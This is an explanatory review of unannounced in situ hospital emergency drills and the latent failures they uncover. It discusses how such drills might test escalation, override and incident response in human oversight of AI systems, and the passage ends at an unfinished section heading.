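# Drills inside real organisations as a way to find latent failures in human oversight of AI

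## What is a drill inside a working organisation, and what is it looking for?

A drill inside a working organisation is a staged emergency that the organisation runs in its own workplace, with the staff and equipment that would handle a real one. Hospitals run them on working wards to give staff practice and to find out what is wrong with the ward. Organisations that build or use AI systems also count on people to step in when something rare goes wrong, so similar drills may be useful to them.

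*Hospital-wide cardiac arrest in situ simulation* (Bentley, Meshel and colleagues, 2022) describes one such drill on the labour ward of Elmhurst, a city hospital in New York. A mannequin stood in for a previously well woman, 38 weeks pregnant, whose heart had suddenly stopped. The team may then have to deliver the baby by emergency caesarean while resuscitation continues, and the hospital's goal was to start the caesarean within four minutes. The team gave effective chest compressions, worked well together and knew the resuscitation protocol, but they could not get a scalpel quickly. The hospital had no standard place for scalpels outside the operating room, and nobody on the team had ever needed to find one in a hurry.

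The delay came from a weakness in the ward, though an observer who only timed the response might have blamed a slow team. The team already knew what to do, so another resuscitation course would not have helped, and a different team on the next shift would probably have had to hunt for the scalpel too. The weakness existed before the drill, because someone had chosen a poor place to keep scalpels or, more likely, because no one had chosen a place at all.

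### Active and latent failures

The usual vocabulary comes from accident research. The psychologist James Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, distinguished two ways people contribute to disasters. An active failure is an error or rule violation that does harm at once, usually by someone at the front line, such as a pilot, train driver or control-room operator. A latent failure is a decision or action whose damage can lie dormant for a long time, until it combines with a local trigger such as an active failure, a technical fault or unusual conditions. Its defining feature is that it was present well before anyone could have recognised that an accident was developing. The people who create latent failures, such as designers, senior managers, regulators and maintenance staff, tend to be far from the accident in time and place.

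One of Reason's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open. Leaving the doors open was an active failure. The crew was already overworked and understaffed before the ship sailed, and management was already pressing hard for ships to keep to the timetable.

Reason also gave figures from nuclear power, where an industry institute had traced 180 reported events from 1983 and 1984 to 387 root causes. Reason estimated that plant operators had initiated only about 8% of them. Most of the rest came from maintenance or managers' decisions. The exact share deserves little weight, because the data cover one industry over two years and the split depends on how far back the analysts traced each cause.

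Later medical writing, such as StatPearls' *Latent Safety Threat Identification via Medical Simulation* (2023), often uses the term "latent conditions" instead of "latent failures". In hospital studies, a "latent safety threat" is a latent failure that could harm patients.

Reason compared latent failures to pathogens that live in the body without causing illness until something else weakens it, but acknowledged that the comparison was "far from being a workable theory". The comparison would be of little use if investigators could recognise latent failures only by working backwards from an accident. A drill tries to get round this problem by supplying the trigger without the harm, so that people can then look at what failed.

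Reason argues that organisations miss latent failures mostly because of poor feedback. Accident reports reach managers too late to prevent the accident, and the findings of audits of unsafe behaviour usually go no higher than supervisors. Reason thought that channels for reporting latent failures to top management were rare in practice. Managers who do see a bad safety record can blame careless operators, and they are more comfortable with that explanation when they can list many safety devices and procedures already in place.

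Hospital drills show how a latent failure gets past the usual checks. Training misses some failures, because a course can teach a team when to operate without teaching them where the ward keeps its scalpels. Audits miss others. At Elmhurst, Bentley and colleagues found an airway cart with no breathing tubes, although someone had signed a stocking list that included them. In another drill there, a nurse quickly fetched a new kit for putting a line into a patient's bone, as the procedure required, but when the doctor opened it, it held only child-sized needles, and the patient was an adult. The drill organisers had the kit restocked, and later that day staff on the unit used it in a real cardiac arrest. The hospital then set up a new check on these kits throughout the building, because whoever had packed that one wrongly could have packed others wrongly too.

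Written emergency plans have a similar weakness, because they rely on buttons, phone numbers and doors that nobody tries on an ordinary day. Some of Elmhurst's bedside buttons were labelled "Code Blue", the common hospital call for a cardiac arrest, but rang at the nursing station and did not summon the arrest team. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* (Lawson, Smith and McCue, 2020) reports drills at a New Orleans hospital in which staff discovered that nobody had activated the emergency buttons in a newly opened unit, that they had the wrong number for the emergency operator, and that they did not carry the key to the hospital's own birth centre. *Simulation-based education to improve management of refractory anaphylaxis in an allergy clinic* describes a drill in which the emergency call had to pass through several intermediaries and was never heard in the clinic's building.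 The cart of resuscitation equipment took 12 minutes to arrive. Four months later, after repairs to the process, it took one minute in a real emergency. This example illustrates the mechanism, but one drill and one emergency are little evidence of how large the benefit usually is.

### What each kind of exercise leaves out

These drills are a form of in situ simulation, in which an event is simulated in the real workplace with the usual staff and equipment. At Elmhurst, only the mannequin and its monitor were props. Whoever turned up formed the team, and they had to fetch the ward's own defibrillator, drugs cart and other equipment.

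The main advantages of a simulation laboratory over a ward are time and quiet. The New Orleans programme runs a half-day course in its simulation centre for 24 people at a time, using mannequins that can give birth, and its organisers keep long and complicated scenarios for that setting. They consider the centre best for scenarios such as a mother's cardiac arrest with an emergency caesarean. Elmhurst ran that same scenario on the ward, where it exposed the scalpel problem. Both choices are defensible, but in a laboratory the organisers supply the instruments, so the exercise leaves out the ward's own cupboards, telephones, doors and staffing.

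In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. American emergency planners class this as a discussion-based exercise. Such exercises are meant to familiarise people with plans and procedures or to develop new ones, according to CalHospitalPrepare's *What is the difference between a tabletop exercise, a drill*. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US federal emergency agency FEMA, classes drills as operations-based exercises, in which people actually react by starting communications or mobilising staff and resources. A tabletop exercise is cheap and can bring senior people into the room, but nobody carries out the actions they describe. Someone says they would press the emergency button, and the conversation moves on without anyone learning whether the button works.

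An announced drill takes place in the real workplace, but the participants know when it is coming. They tend to prepare, and they know where the "patient" will be, so the drill does not test whether the call reaches them, how long they take to find the place or who happens to be free. In an unannounced drill, the participants may know that drills take place, but not when. Elmhurst's staff, for example, received monthly emails telling them to expect drills, with no dates.

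Unannounced drills on a working ward also have gaps. Most of the drills at Elmhurst lasted between 5 and 15 minutes, which was too short to cover the later stages of an emergency. Organisers also agree "no-go" criteria in advance, the conditions under which they will cancel or move a drill to protect real patients. Lawson and colleagues sometimes had to postpone drills when patients on the unit were very ill, particularly on night shifts with few staff. Postponing is the right decision, but it presumably means that too few drills take place on the worst nights.

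### The debrief

Right after the drill, participants and observers hold a debrief, a structured discussion of what went wrong and why. At Elmhurst it took 10 to 30 minutes, often longer than the drill. One or two trained clinicians led it while a colleague took notes, and reviewers later went through the video. Participants were told beforehand that the purpose was to assess the system and the team's performance, not to grade individuals.

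An observer can see a delay but usually not the reason for it. A common way to find the reason is advocacy-inquiry, which *Healthcare Simulation Dictionary* (Lioce, Lopreiato and colleagues, 2025) defines as a method in which the observer first states what they saw and then asks the participants to explain their thoughts or actions. On the labour ward, the observer might say they saw people leave the room to look for a scalpel, then ask where they expected to find one. The problem is storage if everybody names a different cupboard, but restocking if they all name the same cupboard and it was empty. Timing the delay would not distinguish these two problems, which need different repairs.

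All of this depends on people willing to talk openly in front of colleagues from other professions, some of them senior. StatPearls warns that such mixed groups can be hard to lead and recommends bringing in someone with formal debriefing experience. Elmhurst's organisers emailed participants afterwards to tell them what the hospital had fixed, hoping they would think the next drill worth their time.

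### Human oversight of AI, and the route a concern has to travel

Reason observed in the 1990 paper that cheap computing had left operators of power stations and chemical plants increasingly remote from the processes they nominally controlled, with little to do much of the time except watch. People who oversee AI systems are often in the same position.

Human oversight is the people and procedures meant to notice when an AI system goes wrong and to correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller definition from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that the organisation has given named people the job and trained them for it. One or more people have to monitor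 the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe.

The Dagstuhl framework divides oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they appear, systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases, and compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU authority, concentrates on the real-time layer, where at least one person monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. A drill based on this narrower definition would only need to test the person at the screen, but one based on the wider definition should also reach the people whom that person has to call.

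Gaube and colleagues use a hypothetical radiology case to show how far a concern may have to travel. An AI tool checks head scans for bleeding and drafts the report. It reports one scan as normal, but the radiologist, the overseer in this case, sees a bleed. The radiologist needs several things to notice the bleed, including the skill to read the scan independently, a viewer that shows the original image, enough time to look, and the standing to disagree with the tool.

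The next step is the override, in which an overseer rejects, reverses or stops what an AI system does. Here, the radiologist rewrites the report, which requires software that allows the change and the authority to sign a report that contradicts the tool. This makes one patient safer, but the tool is still reading other patients' scans.

Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority or expertise. The radiologist files a discrepancy report, and a clinical safety officer compares it with others to look for a pattern. If there is one, the radiology governance committee can restrict the tool to certain groups of patients. This step needs a reporting channel that somebody reads, logs that show whether the same error has happened elsewhere, an officer who can bring the matter to the committee, and a committee with the power to act.

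Once the hospital recognises a failure, it begins incident response, the organised work of containing, investigating and repairing the failure. In the example, the clinical lead suspends the tool for the affected diagnoses, informs the hospital's digital team and reports the problem to the vendor. The clinical lead needs the authority to suspend the tool and a practical way to switch it off. The investigators need stored cases to replay. Somebody also needs the power to insist on a repair before the tool comes back into use, and a contact at the vendor who answers.

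Workplaces differ in who can stop the system. In the framework's air traffic control example, controllers and supervisors can disable a malfunctioning AI function during the shift and return to manual procedures. In radiology, the decision to suspend belongs to people who may not be in the building. That may be reasonable for slower work, but it makes stopping the tool depend on reaching someone, and hospital drills suggest that this is a weak point. *Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* (Knight, MacGloin and colleagues, 2017) lists difficulty reaching consultants through the switchboard among the problems that drills exposed in a children's intensive care unit. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) Modelling to Assess the Factors* examines a mental health hospital where nobody on the ward had the job of letting the emergency team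 in.

A route that exists in the formal rules can also be unavailable in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories of support, and their advisers had formal authority to override it. According to the EDPS, the advisers were overworked and poorly trained, they lacked clear guidance on when to override the algorithm, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A review of the formal rules alone would have missed these problems.

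Some gaps in oversight can be found by filling in a form. When Gaube and colleagues completed their own documentation template for an AI hiring system, they noticed that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. Running a drill to find a weakness like this takes more work than necessary. Drills are more useful for checking what a form cannot establish, such as whether the alert arrives, whether anyone answers the phone and whether the off switch works.

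None of these steps begins unless the overseer notices something, and automation bias can prevent that. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when their own judgement or other evidence should have led them to reject it. This problem has no close counterpart when the fault is a missing scalpel. As EDPS points out, an overseer who accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it has in effect made the decision automated.

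The question is whether developers, who build AI systems, and deployers, who use them in their own work, could find weaknesses in escalation, override and incident response by staging failures in their own workplaces, as hospitals do. Direct evidence is scarce. Most of the relevant evidence comes from hospitals and other industries that run surprise tests on their staff, and applying it to AI oversight relies largely on argument.

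## What have drills in working hospitals found?

Hospitals that run drills on working wards find about one latent safety threat per drill when they count strictly, and ten or more when they count loosely. Most of this evidence comes from simulated emergencies in which a team has only minutes to act.

### Four programmes

An early and much-copied programme ran in the emergency department of Cincinnati Children's Hospital, which sees more than 90,000 patients a year. Over 12 months, staff responded to 90 unannounced drills across all shifts. The organisers sent the alert through the normal paging system, so staff arrived believing that a real child needed them. Each drill lasted ten minutes, followed by a ten-minute debrief in which a facilitator filled in a standard checklist. The organisers recorded 73 latent safety threats, or one for every 1.2 drills. Of these, 26 concerned equipment, 25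 systems and resources, and 22 medication. Participants spotted about a third of the threats.

The Elmhurst programme, which exposed the scalpel problem and the wrongly packed needle kit, covered more of the hospital. Bentley and colleagues ran 74 unannounced cardiac arrest drills over two years in nine areas, including the lobby, although almost two-thirds took place on the labour ward or in the adult emergency department. They found hundreds of threats, which came to 106 once duplicates were merged, or 1.43 per drill. Of these, 41 concerned resources and systems, 36 technical skill, 21 equipment and 8 medication. The most common single problem was that staff used the defibrillator wrongly or did not know how to use it, which happened 29 times.

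*In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest* (Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues, 2023) reports 36 unannounced drills in four Danish hospitals. In each drill, a nurse or nursing assistant answered an ordinary patient call and found an unresponsive mannequin in the bed. Two researchers independently reviewed the videos. They counted only what they called system errors and left out mistakes in treatment and clinical performance, which they reported elsewhere. They found 30 system errors, or 0.8 per drill. Half caused delays, and four forced staff to skip a step. The true number may well be higher, because real emergencies cut six drills short and the debriefers did not ask about system errors unless a participant raised them.

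*Latent Safety Threats and Countermeasures in the Operating Theater* (Long, Webster and colleagues, 2021) covers many more hospitals in less detail. It analyses reports from a national training programme for surgical teams at 21 public hospitals in New Zealand. Teams trained in their own operating theatres, using their own equipment on a simulated patient who might bleed heavily or develop an airway problem. Instructors then wrote a report, and 77 of the 103 reports described threats clearly enough to classify. The researchers counted the reports and hospitals in which each kind of problem appeared, but did not calculate a rate per drill. Teamwork problems came up at 20 of the 21 hospitals, gaps in knowledge or skill at 19, and problems with the design, availability or upkeep of equipment at 18. This makes the findings from Cincinnati or Elmhurst hard to dismiss as the failings of one badly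 run hospital.

### What was wrong

Researchers classify their findings differently, so their categories are hard to compare. Staff at both Elmhurst and one of the Danish hospitals could not find the step stool that a rescuer stands on to give chest compressions. Bentley and colleagues classified this as an equipment problem, while Stærk and colleagues called it a human error.

Category names can also be misleading. *Detecting latent safety threats in an interprofessional training* (Couto, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) describes 49 scheduled drills in an emergency department in São Paulo. Equipment was the largest category, with 23 of 56 threats, but only about eight of the 23 involved something missing, hard to find or broken. In most of the others, people used equipment badly, for example by fitting a ventilation mask upside down. Sorting the findings by what somebody would have to fix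 is more useful, and gives four rough groups: equipment, staffing and roles, communication, and procedures.

The equipment faults that drills find are often mundane. In Denmark, one portable defibrillator had no electrodes, and another had such old batteries that it could deliver a shock only when plugged into the wall. A sealed set of anaesthetic equipment was incomplete, though staff would normally take the seal to mean that everything was there. In a New Zealand operating theatre, closing the lid of a rapid-infusion machine pressed its stop button. Finding faults like these depends almost entirely on using the ward's real equipment, which a laboratory exercise leaves out.

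Staffing problems included both too many people and too few. Elmhurst's teams failed to assign roles 27 times and had no identified leader 15 times, and the room was overcrowded 12 times, partly because several people had come to do the same job. The São Paulo list includes an oversized team, an undersized team and a doctor who arrived late. The hospital later created fixed emergency teams of six to eight people with defined roles. In New Zealand, some team leaders had too much to do while their colleagues waited to be given a task. According to one report, nurses could check blood for a transfusion but were not accredited to connect it to the patient's drip.

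The doctor's lateness and the shortage of staff depended on the real rota, and the transfusion problem depended on real rules about who may do what. Confusion over who is in charge could also appear in a laboratory if the same mixture of people turned up. That mixture would have been hard to arrange at Elmhurst, because many of the responders were working together for the first time. Couto and colleagues found no significant difference between shifts, although managers in São Paulo had expected nights to be the most vulnerable time. The study included only 15 night drills, so it could easily have missed a difference.

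In one of the two kinds of communication failure, the message did not get through. Of the 30 Danish errors, 14 concerned the systems for calling help. A priority call to all the nurses' phones failed to interrupt ordinary calls, and one call for the cardiac arrest team gave the wrong location. Four of the errors were alert panels that did not work, which could force staff to leave the patient's room to fetch colleagues. One hospital had trouble with telephone alarms that the others avoided because they had newer software. These problems depend on the building's own wiring, phones and software, and Stærk and colleagues argue that a simulation centre would not have revealed them. They are probably the hospital findings most relevant to escalation in AI oversight, because an overseer's warning also has to reach somebody through a real channel, but the analogy is not evidence about AI.

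At other times people noticed a mistake but did not speak up. The Cincinnati organisers scripted a human mistake into about 5% of their drills. In one, the senior doctor deliberately gave the patient electric shocks in a sequence that guidelines did not recommend. Several members of the team, including a senior trainee, admitted in the debrief that they had known it was wrong but had not intervened because he was the senior doctor. This finding probably depends on having the real hierarchy in the room, but it does not depend on the building or the stock. It resembles a failed override, in which overseers notice an error and let it stand. But the authority here was a person, and we cannot infer from a single drill how people would treat a machine.

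Procedures failed when they had awkward steps or when staff did not know them. Petrosoniak, Fan and colleagues ran 12 unannounced drills with the trauma team of a Toronto hospital (*Trauma Resuscitation Using in situ Simulation Team Training (TRUST) study*, 2021). In one, the patient waited 23 minutes for blood after the team activated the massive bleeding procedure. The procedure required two phone calls but the nurses had made only one, and the porters took a roundabout route from the blood bank. The hospital gave the porters a better route and tried out a one-call system. At ten of the New Zealand hospitals, staff did not know the local process for ordering blood. At 12, they had trouble finding or using the written emergency checklists, which one report described as mixed up with other things and kept in different places. A drill can find such problems only if it includes the real blood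 bank, corridors and place where staff keep the checklists.

Causes further from the bedside hardly appear in these lists. Reason expected to find many latent failures among managers, designers and regulators, but only eight of the 77 New Zealand reports mentioned organisational or management factors, and one mentioned national institutions or regulation. The more likely explanation seems to be that instructors wrote down what they could see from inside the room, though such factors may rarely matter in an operating theatre. Long and colleagues acknowledge that patient safety research in general has trouble tracing problems to distant causes. A drill may therefore show that a cart is empty without showing which decision about budgets, purchasing or staffing left it that way.

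### Why do the counts differ so much?

*Interdisciplinary in situ simulation-based medical education in the emergency department* (Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues, 2019) reports 366 threats in 35 unannounced drills at a teaching hospital in Nepal. The rate, 10.45 per drill, is about 13 times the rate in Cincinnati. The Nepalese department may have had more problems, but much of the gap comes from differences in what was counted.

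Skill errors make the largest difference. In Nepal, 157 of the 366 entries are mistakes by individuals, such as interrupting chest compressions (27 times) or delaying an electric shock (16 times). Most of the 64 medication entries are wrong or badly timed doses, and the 132 team entries include 22 occasions when nobody summed up the situation. Only 13 entries concern equipment, or about 0.4 per drill. If Shrestha and colleagues had counted as the Danish researchers did, their rate might have been lower than Denmark's. The Nepalese department was not necessarily better equipped, because the drills were largely for teaching and the facilitators may not have looked hard for faults. Of the 45 participants who answered a questionnaire, 17 were interns and nearly three-quarters had worked for less than a year, so a long list of skill errors is unsurprising.

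Including knowledge gaps in the count may also raise the number of findings per drill. *In Situ Simulation*, a systematic review about intensive care, cites another set of 64 drills at the Cincinnati children's hospital, which identified 134 threats and knowledge gaps. That is about two per drill, more than double the rate in the emergency department, although the two sets of drills may have differed in other ways.

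Repeated problems can inflate a count even more. Petrosoniak and colleagues recorded 843 events in their 12 drills, about 70 per drill, because they counted a problem each time it recurred. One problem, a vital-signs monitor placed where team members could not easily see it, accounts for 92 events. The 843 events belong to only 38 kinds of problem, so counting each kind once would have given about three per drill.

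Elmhurst's practice of merging duplicates has the opposite drawback. The number of distinct threats per drill will tend to fall over time even if nobody repairs anything, because later drills will find fewer problems that are not already on the hospital's list.

Neither method is always right. People struggled 92 times to see the monitor, but that problem needed only one change to the room, whereas four broken alert panels need four repairs. Stærk and colleagues list each broken panel separately, which makes sense for a maintenance department.

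| Programme | Drills | Threats | Per drill | What went into the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Danish hospitals (Stærk and colleagues) | 36 | 30 | 0.8 | System errors only, with repeated faults listed separately |
| Cincinnati emergency department | 90 | 73 | 0.8 | Threats noted on a debriefing checklist |
| São Paulo emergency department (Couto and colleagues) | 49 | 56 | 1.1 | Threats noted on a similar checklist, including many skill errors |
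| Elmhurst, hospital-wide (Bentley and colleagues) | 74 | 106 | 1.4 | Distinct threats after merging duplicates, including skill errors |
| Nepalese emergency department (Shrestha and colleagues) | 35 | 366 | 10.5 | Every occurrence, including skill errors |
| Toronto trauma team (Petrosoniak and colleagues) | 12 | 843 | 70 | Every occurrence, as coded by specialists from video |

Other programmes fall between these extremes. Congenie and colleagues classified 1,318 threats from 232 simulations, an average of 5.7 per simulation, according to a summary of their 2023 article by AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality.

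The number of threats found also depends on who is watching. Toronto's observers were specialists in human factors, the study of how people interact with equipment, surroundings and each other. They could replay video of the whole room, and they found threats that the participants had not mentioned in the debrief. The New Zealand instructors had no specific training in recognising latent threats, and some left that part of the form blank, so a hospital could not tell whether its theatre was safe or the instructor had been in a hurry.

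Specialists can also disagree. Petrosoniak and colleagues measured how consistently their experts assigned events to broad themes, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The score was 0.43 for the second drill and rose to 0.85 by the fourth, after which one expert coded the remaining videos alone. The first few counts in any organisation's new programme will probably be unreliable.

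### How good is the research as a whole?

One of two reviews of this literature, Grace and O'Malley's *Using in Situ Simulation to Identify Latent Safety Threats in Emergency Medicine* (2024), searched 2,921 articles and found 15 studies that were set in working emergency departments and aimed to identify latent threats. Researchers most often collected the threats during the debrief (66%), and less often during the drill itself (33%) or by using video (20%). Equipment was the most commonly reported kind of threat (83%), followed by teamwork and communication (67%). This ranking deserves only modest confidence, because researchers use the word "equipment" so differently.

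Grace and O'Malley also report that the highest yield, 43 threats per case, came from combining several methods with observers from different professions. This matches the number of "critical" threats per drill in Toronto, where the researchers counted a threat again each time it recurred. More observers with better cameras probably find more problems, but this figure greatly overstates the increase.

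Lounsbury, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *The use of healthcare simulation to identify and address latent safety threats*, reviewed 66 studies from all areas of healthcare, published between 2014 and 2024. They mainly criticise how researchers in the field work. A third of the studies gave no method for identifying threats, and about two-fifths gave none for analysing them. Of the 49 that used the term "latent safety threat", only 31 defined it. Many borrowed the definition from Cincinnati, which covers threats that arise from the system and that staff and managers had not previously recognised. Most of the individual skill errors in the Nepalese count would not meet that definition unless someone traced them to a weakness in training or staffing.

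Lounsbury and colleagues were particularly interested in systems theory, by which they mean understanding work through how its parts interact and feed back on one another. Only 13 of the 66 studies clearly used it throughout, 29 used it partly or implicitly, and in the other 24 the reviewers saw little or no sign of it.

The delayed blood in Toronto shows why this might matter. Someone who looked only at individual errors would conclude that a nurse had forgotten a phone call and would remind the nurses to make it, while someone who looked at the whole procedure would ask why it needs two calls. Lounsbury and colleagues single out the Toronto study as a good example of using theory throughout. Elmhurst's published examples are more mixed. Bentley and colleagues list a lack of education, training and practice among the causes of five of their seven examples, but one of those five also involved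 the misleading "Code Blue" label, which the hospital removed.

This criticism has limits. Lounsbury and colleagues could judge only what researchers had written down, and a team may think carefully about its system without citing any theory. The review also did not test whether studies guided by systems theory found more serious threats or prevented more harm. The case for using systems theory here therefore rests mostly on a fairly persuasive argument.

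According to both reviews, many of these projects aimed to improve one hospital rather than to produce general knowledge. That is a sensible use of a hospital's time, since a ward that finds its defibrillator has no electrodes can fix that whether or not the finding applies elsewhere. But it makes the literature a poor basis for predicting how many problems a drill would find in other organisations, and an AI company should not expect to find one latent failure per drill just because Cincinnati did. The published rates may be too high even for hospitals, because those whose drills found nothing interesting have less reason to publish.

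### What does a count show about harm?

None of the four main studies measured whether the drills improved patients' outcomes. Hospitals work around many latent threats every day. *System Factors Affecting Patient Safety in the OR* examines real, planned keyhole operations and reports a median of 14 safety threats per operation, along with a median of 12 "resilience supports", the features that help a team cope. An operation can therefore go well despite a long list of threats. A drill that records only the threats will miss what normally keeps them from hurting anyone, which may be one experienced nurse who knows where everything is.

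There is also little evidence on whether teams improved. In Cincinnati, a reviewer rated teamwork in about a third of the recorded drills and saw no clear trend over the year, although most of the ratings were high. Shrestha and colleagues cite an observational study in which survival after cardiac arrest rose to about 50% as the number of practice drills increased. But other aspects of care may have improved over the same period, and if the drills did help, it could have been because staff practised and not because the drills found latent threats.

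A change in the count is also hard to interpret. If a hospital finds fewer threats this year than last, it may have fixed some, the staff may have learned the scenario, or the observers may have grown tired of filling in the form. If an organisation rewarded departments for low counts, they would probably report fewer threats. Totals also treat trivial and serious faults alike. In the Nepalese total, lubricant that was not immediately to hand counts as much as a broken suction machine.

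Elmhurst and Toronto tried to deal with this by scoring seriousness. Doctors rated each threat's frequency and severity on scales of 1 to 4, then multiplied the two. Toronto treated a score of 8 or more as critical, while Elmhurst required more than 8 for its high-risk group. A fault that doctors consider rare but catastrophic scores only 4, the same as a very common nuisance, and so falls below both thresholds. Elmhurst could still mark a threat as needing immediate repair, and did so for four, including a resuscitation cart with no defibrillator pads. An organisation that worries mainly about rare disasters, as some AI developers do, would need a different way to set priorities.

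The Danish researchers' list of faults is more informative than their total, because it records what each fault delayed, what staff had to do instead or which step they left out. In one case, the team could not find the instrument for placing a breathing tube in an unorganised cart, so they did not place one. This happened in a simulation, and nobody can say how many real patients the fault would have affected. But the hospital can learn from the list what to repair and why, which it cannot learn from a rate of 0.8 faults per drill.

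## Does it matter that the drill is in the real workplace and comes as a surprise?

Holding a drill in the real workplace seems to help an organisation find its own faults, although participants learn about as much in a training room. The value of surprise is less certain. The argument for it is good, but the most direct comparison of announced and unannounced drills covers only 18 drills. Elmhurst, Cincinnati and several other hospitals held surprise drills in the real workplace, so we can't tell from their results how much the setting and the surprise each contributed.

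### The real workplace

Professional opinion favours running simulations on the ward. SSIH (2026), a professional society for simulation in healthcare, describes in situ simulation as a way to uncover latent safety threats before they affect patients. That is probably right, but it doesn't show that a ward is better than a simulation centre, and few researchers have compared the two.

The best comparison of real and imitation workplaces is a randomised trial at Rigshospitalet, a university hospital in Copenhagen, which Sørensen, Østergaard and colleagues (2017) discuss in *Design of simulation-based medical education*. In 2013 the researchers randomly assigned 100 midwives, nurses and doctors to teams of ten. Half of the teams trained in the real delivery room and operating theatre. The other half trained in the doctors' on-call room, set up as a delivery room, and the corner of a lecture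 hall, set up as an operating theatre. Every team practised the same two emergencies, a caesarean after the umbilical cord had slipped out ahead of the baby and heavy bleeding after a birth. Everyone knew the date in advance, so surprise could not have affected the result.

The setting made almost no measurable difference to what people learned. Scores on a 40-question test rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups. Experts who watched videos of the teams rated the two groups' performance about equally, and the stress hormone cortisol rose by similar amounts. Staff who trained on the ward did find the exercise more authentic.

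The teams on the ward did suggest more changes to the organisation, especially to its equipment. This result matters most for finding latent failures, but it is one of the trial's weaker ones. The lead researcher took the notes in the debriefs and knew which group was which. The researchers did not check how many of the suggestions pointed to a real fault. In a questionnaire, the two groups gave similar answers about whether the simulation had inspired changes to procedures or guidelines. The published table of suggestions also had the two groups' headings swapped on two pages until the journal issued a *Correction* (2017), so earlier readers may have credited some of the ideas to the wrong group.

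Other comparisons also found that people learn about equally well in different places. Sørensen and colleagues cite another randomised trial, which compared a simulation centre with a training room inside the hospital and found no difference in knowledge, basic tasks or teamwork. *Teamwork Skills in Actual, In Situ, and In-Center Pediatric Emergencies* (Couto, Kerrey and colleagues, 2015) compared videos of teams treating children in several settings. According to the review, the teams performed equally well in each, though staff preferred to train on the ward.

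As the Cincinnati organisers had expected, they found more threats in the emergency department than in the laboratory. Their emergency department drills exposed nearly one threat each, while their earlier laboratory courses had exposed 24 threats, or about one for every seven simulations. The setting may not explain all of the difference, because the laboratory courses mainly taught teamwork, whereas finding threats was a main aim of the emergency department drills and the facilitators had a checklist for it.

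Even the laboratory courses exposed some threats, because nurses in the debriefs described problems in their own department that the doctors had not known about. At least some latent failures are therefore already known to the people who work around them, and a good conversation may be enough to reveal them. Drills on the ward are more useful for finding faults that nobody has noticed yet, such as a cart that everyone wrongly assumes is full.

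*Simulation to assess the safety of new healthcare teams and new facilities* (Geis, Pio and colleagues, 2011) describes 24 simulations run before a satellite hospital with a children's emergency department opened. They took place over three months, first in a laboratory and then in the new building. The department would have no trainee doctors or subspecialists, so the planners had to work out who would do what. Participants rated their own workload, and the ratings were highest for the nurse responsible for medicines during a resuscitation. The organisers concluded that they had to change how medicines were delivered. The simulations in the new building exposed 37 threats involving equipment, staff and resources.

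Teamwork scores were lower in the new building than in the laboratory. This may be because a real building is harder to work in, or because these simulations came later and had a different purpose. The study is more useful as an example of how to divide the work between the two settings. The planners settled the roles in the laboratory, where they could replay the video and try again, and then ran simulations in the new building to find its faults.

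Assuming AI oversight follows the same pattern, a company could use a copy of the screen in a meeting room to teach its overseers how to stop a system. But it would need to use the real accounts to find out whether the person on call has one with permission to stop the system.

### Announced and unannounced drills in Quebec

Truchot, Raymond-Dufresne and colleagues (2026), in *IN SITU*, compared announced and unannounced drills at a trauma hospital in Quebec whose emergency department receives about 67,000 visits a year. Between March and October 2021, teams responded to simulated severe injuries and cardiac arrests in the department's resuscitation area. One researcher at each drill looked for latent safety threats.

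| | Announced | Unannounced |
|---|---|---|
| Drills planned | 17 | 9 |
| Drills cancelled | 4 (23%) | 4 (44%) |
| Drills held | 13 | 5 |
| Who took part | Volunteers, before their shift | Staff on duty |
| Start times | 12 of 13 between 6:45 and 8:00 | All between 9:30 and 14:30 |
| Threats found | 14 | 5 |
| Threats per drill, with 95% interval | 1.1 (0.6 to 1.8) | 1.0 (0.3 to 2.3) |
| New patients in the six hours before | 18 | 45 |
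| Patients who left unseen in the six hours before | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| Patients who left unseen in the six hours after | 4.4 | 8.4 |

(The patient figures are averages per drill.)

Truchot and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of drill did not differ in the number of threats they identified. The observed rates are close, but the counts are so small that the true rates could still differ widely. The intervals in the table assume that threats turn up independently at a steady average rate (a Poisson process), and each interval gives the range of true rates that fits the count reasonably well. On the same assumption, unannounced drills could find anywhere from about a quarter as many threats per drill as announced ones to nearly three times as many. Threats probably cluster in some drills, which would make the uncertainty even wider.

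A study would have to be much larger to settle the matter. Suppose one kind of drill really finds 1.5 threats on average and the other finds 1. Researchers would need about 80 drills of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. At Cincinnati's pace, each set of 80 would take most of a year.

The types of threat may differ between announced and unannounced drills even if the totals do not. Eight of the 14 threats found in the announced drills involved equipment, compared with one of the five in the unannounced drills, where three involved medication. Truchot and colleagues call the types similar, but five threats from unannounced drills are too few to tell whether they are.

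The announced and unannounced drills also differed in ways other than surprise. Volunteers came in for the announced drills before their shift, usually early in the morning. For the unannounced drills, the organisers used the department's normal alert to call staff who were already at work, always between mid-morning and mid-afternoon. Even with many more drills, this design could not have separated the effect of surprise from the effects of volunteering and time of day.

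The difference in cancellation rates, four out of nine against four out of 17, could also easily have arisen by chance. The reasons for cancelling are more informative. The hospital's infection prevention department stopped the four announced drills that were cancelled, because it did not want staff gathering in one room during a surge of COVID-19. Of the four unannounced drills that were cancelled, two were called off because exhausted nurses refused to take part and two because the department had no nurses to spare. The pandemic made all of this worse, but unannounced drills face nurse shortages in normal times too. Sørensen and colleagues report cancellation rates of 28% to 67% for unannounced drills in earlier studies.

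### Did surprise drive patients away?

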